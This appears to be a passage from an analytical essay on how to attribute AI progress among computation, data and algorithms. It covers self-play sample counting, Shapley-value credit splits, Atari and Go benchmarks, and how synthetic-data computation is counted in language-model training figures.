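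An efficiency gain measured in a simulator may not carry over to a robot. Dorner found benchmarks that use real robots, but too few researchers had used them for a trend to be visible. Progress may also be slower when an agent has to learn from existing recordings, because better exploration methods no longer help.

Published sample counts also usually leave out the samples used during development. Researchers try many settings before the final run, and these trials use only computation in a simulator but would also use expensive samples on a robot. An agent that needs 100,000 steps after fifty trial runs of the same length has used 5.1 million steps in total. Dorner points out that researchers could tune the settings in a simulator, provided that good settings there also work in reality.

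The resources needed to collect a sample can also fall. A more realistic simulator could replace part of the training on real robots, and the samples would again require mainly computation. It is therefore safer to report a gain based on the resources a sample requires today, and show separately what the gain would be if samples required more, than to assume that every saved sample will eventually be valuable.

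### Credit for computation, data and algorithms

Researchers often want to know what share of progress came from more computation and what share from better algorithms. The answer can depend on which change they count first, because the same extra computation might help an old program only a little but a newer one a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore calculated the effect of each change in every possible order and took the average, known as the Shapley value.

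In its summary, Epoch AI attributes about 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to computation, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. The shares depend on which models it compares. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which used no additional data, the algorithmic share was 65 per cent. For the step from AlexNet to BiT-L, a much larger model trained on more images, the shares were 41 per cent for algorithms, 47 per cent for computation and 12 per cent for data.

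This method works for photographs because people collected them separately from training, so a developer can change the number of images and the amount of computation independently. In self-play, the number of samples D is the compute budget C divided by the computation per sample k, so treating data as a separate cause counts part of the budget twice.

Suppose a self-play program's compute budget grows from 100 units to 400, and a shorter search cuts the computation per game from 10 units to 5. The program can then play 80 games instead of 10. This eightfold increase in data combines a fourfold increase from the larger budget with a twofold increase from the shorter search. On a logarithmic scale, two thirds of the growth in data comes from added computation and one third from the algorithm. If the program also learns more from each game, that is a further algorithmic gain.

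The same double counting could arise with Zheng and colleagues' scaling results. For their best agents, a tenfold increase in computation meant 2.7 times as much computation per frame and 3.7 times as many frames, so a separate share for data would count the additional frames twice.

Dorner estimates that the best median Atari score doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they could use only 200 million. Growth under the limit was about 12/23 as fast, so Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples. Computers generate these samples, so much of that half is growth in computation. Dorner includes larger networks and repeated training on the same samples in the other half, so it is not purely algorithmic either.

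Some of the half that Dorner assigns to samples should also be counted as algorithmic progress. Dorner says it is unclear whether DQN would have improved at all with billions of frames. If it would not, the additional frames were useful only because newer agents could learn from them. Dorner's estimate therefore can't give even an approximate share of the gains due to algorithms without a record of how much computation each agent used per frame.

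The most reliable way to divide the credit between algorithms and compute is to run old and new programs with the same budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a study that ran new mathematical optimisation programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. The computers had become about 20 times as fast, while the algorithms had improved by a factor of about 9 for one type of problem and 50 for another. The equivalent for Go would be to train ELF's method with KataGo's budget and KataGo's method with ELF's budget. Nobody has reported such an experiment, and the larger run alone would take over 70 GPU-years.

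Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this experiment for language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for larger models, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made larger training runs possible.

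In its essay, Epoch AI likewise credits much of the gain in effective compute to better data, so it prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress". The distinction is useful for text that people wrote, but in self-play there is no collection of games to improve. Better data come from stronger play, longer searches or a better choice of starting positions, so they are due partly to the algorithm and partly to the computation it uses.

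Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, bring language models closer to self-play. The essay notes that researchers usually count only the computation for training the new model and leave out the older model's. DistilBERT, for example, learned from the larger model BERT and kept 97 per cent of its capabilities, with 3 per cent of BERT's training computation. That is a 33-fold saving if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but including BERT's training brings the total to 103 per cent, so there is no saving on the first copy. If BERT's training computation were divided among ten such models, each would account for 10 + 3 = 13 per cent, a 7.7-fold saving before counting the computation for running BERT to produce the training data.

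The same issue affects Anthropic's recent figures. 机器之心 reports that, according to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says McCandlish later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, the figure covers the attempts each model generated during training.

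Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require so much of it. Experiments use computation to find better algorithms, and a company can spread that computation over many models. The computation used to generate synthetic data is part of the training total, like the computation used to play games in self-play. If an earlier model wrote some of Claude's training data and the 10²⁶ figure leaves that computation out, part of the apparent algorithmic progress is due to computation from another run.
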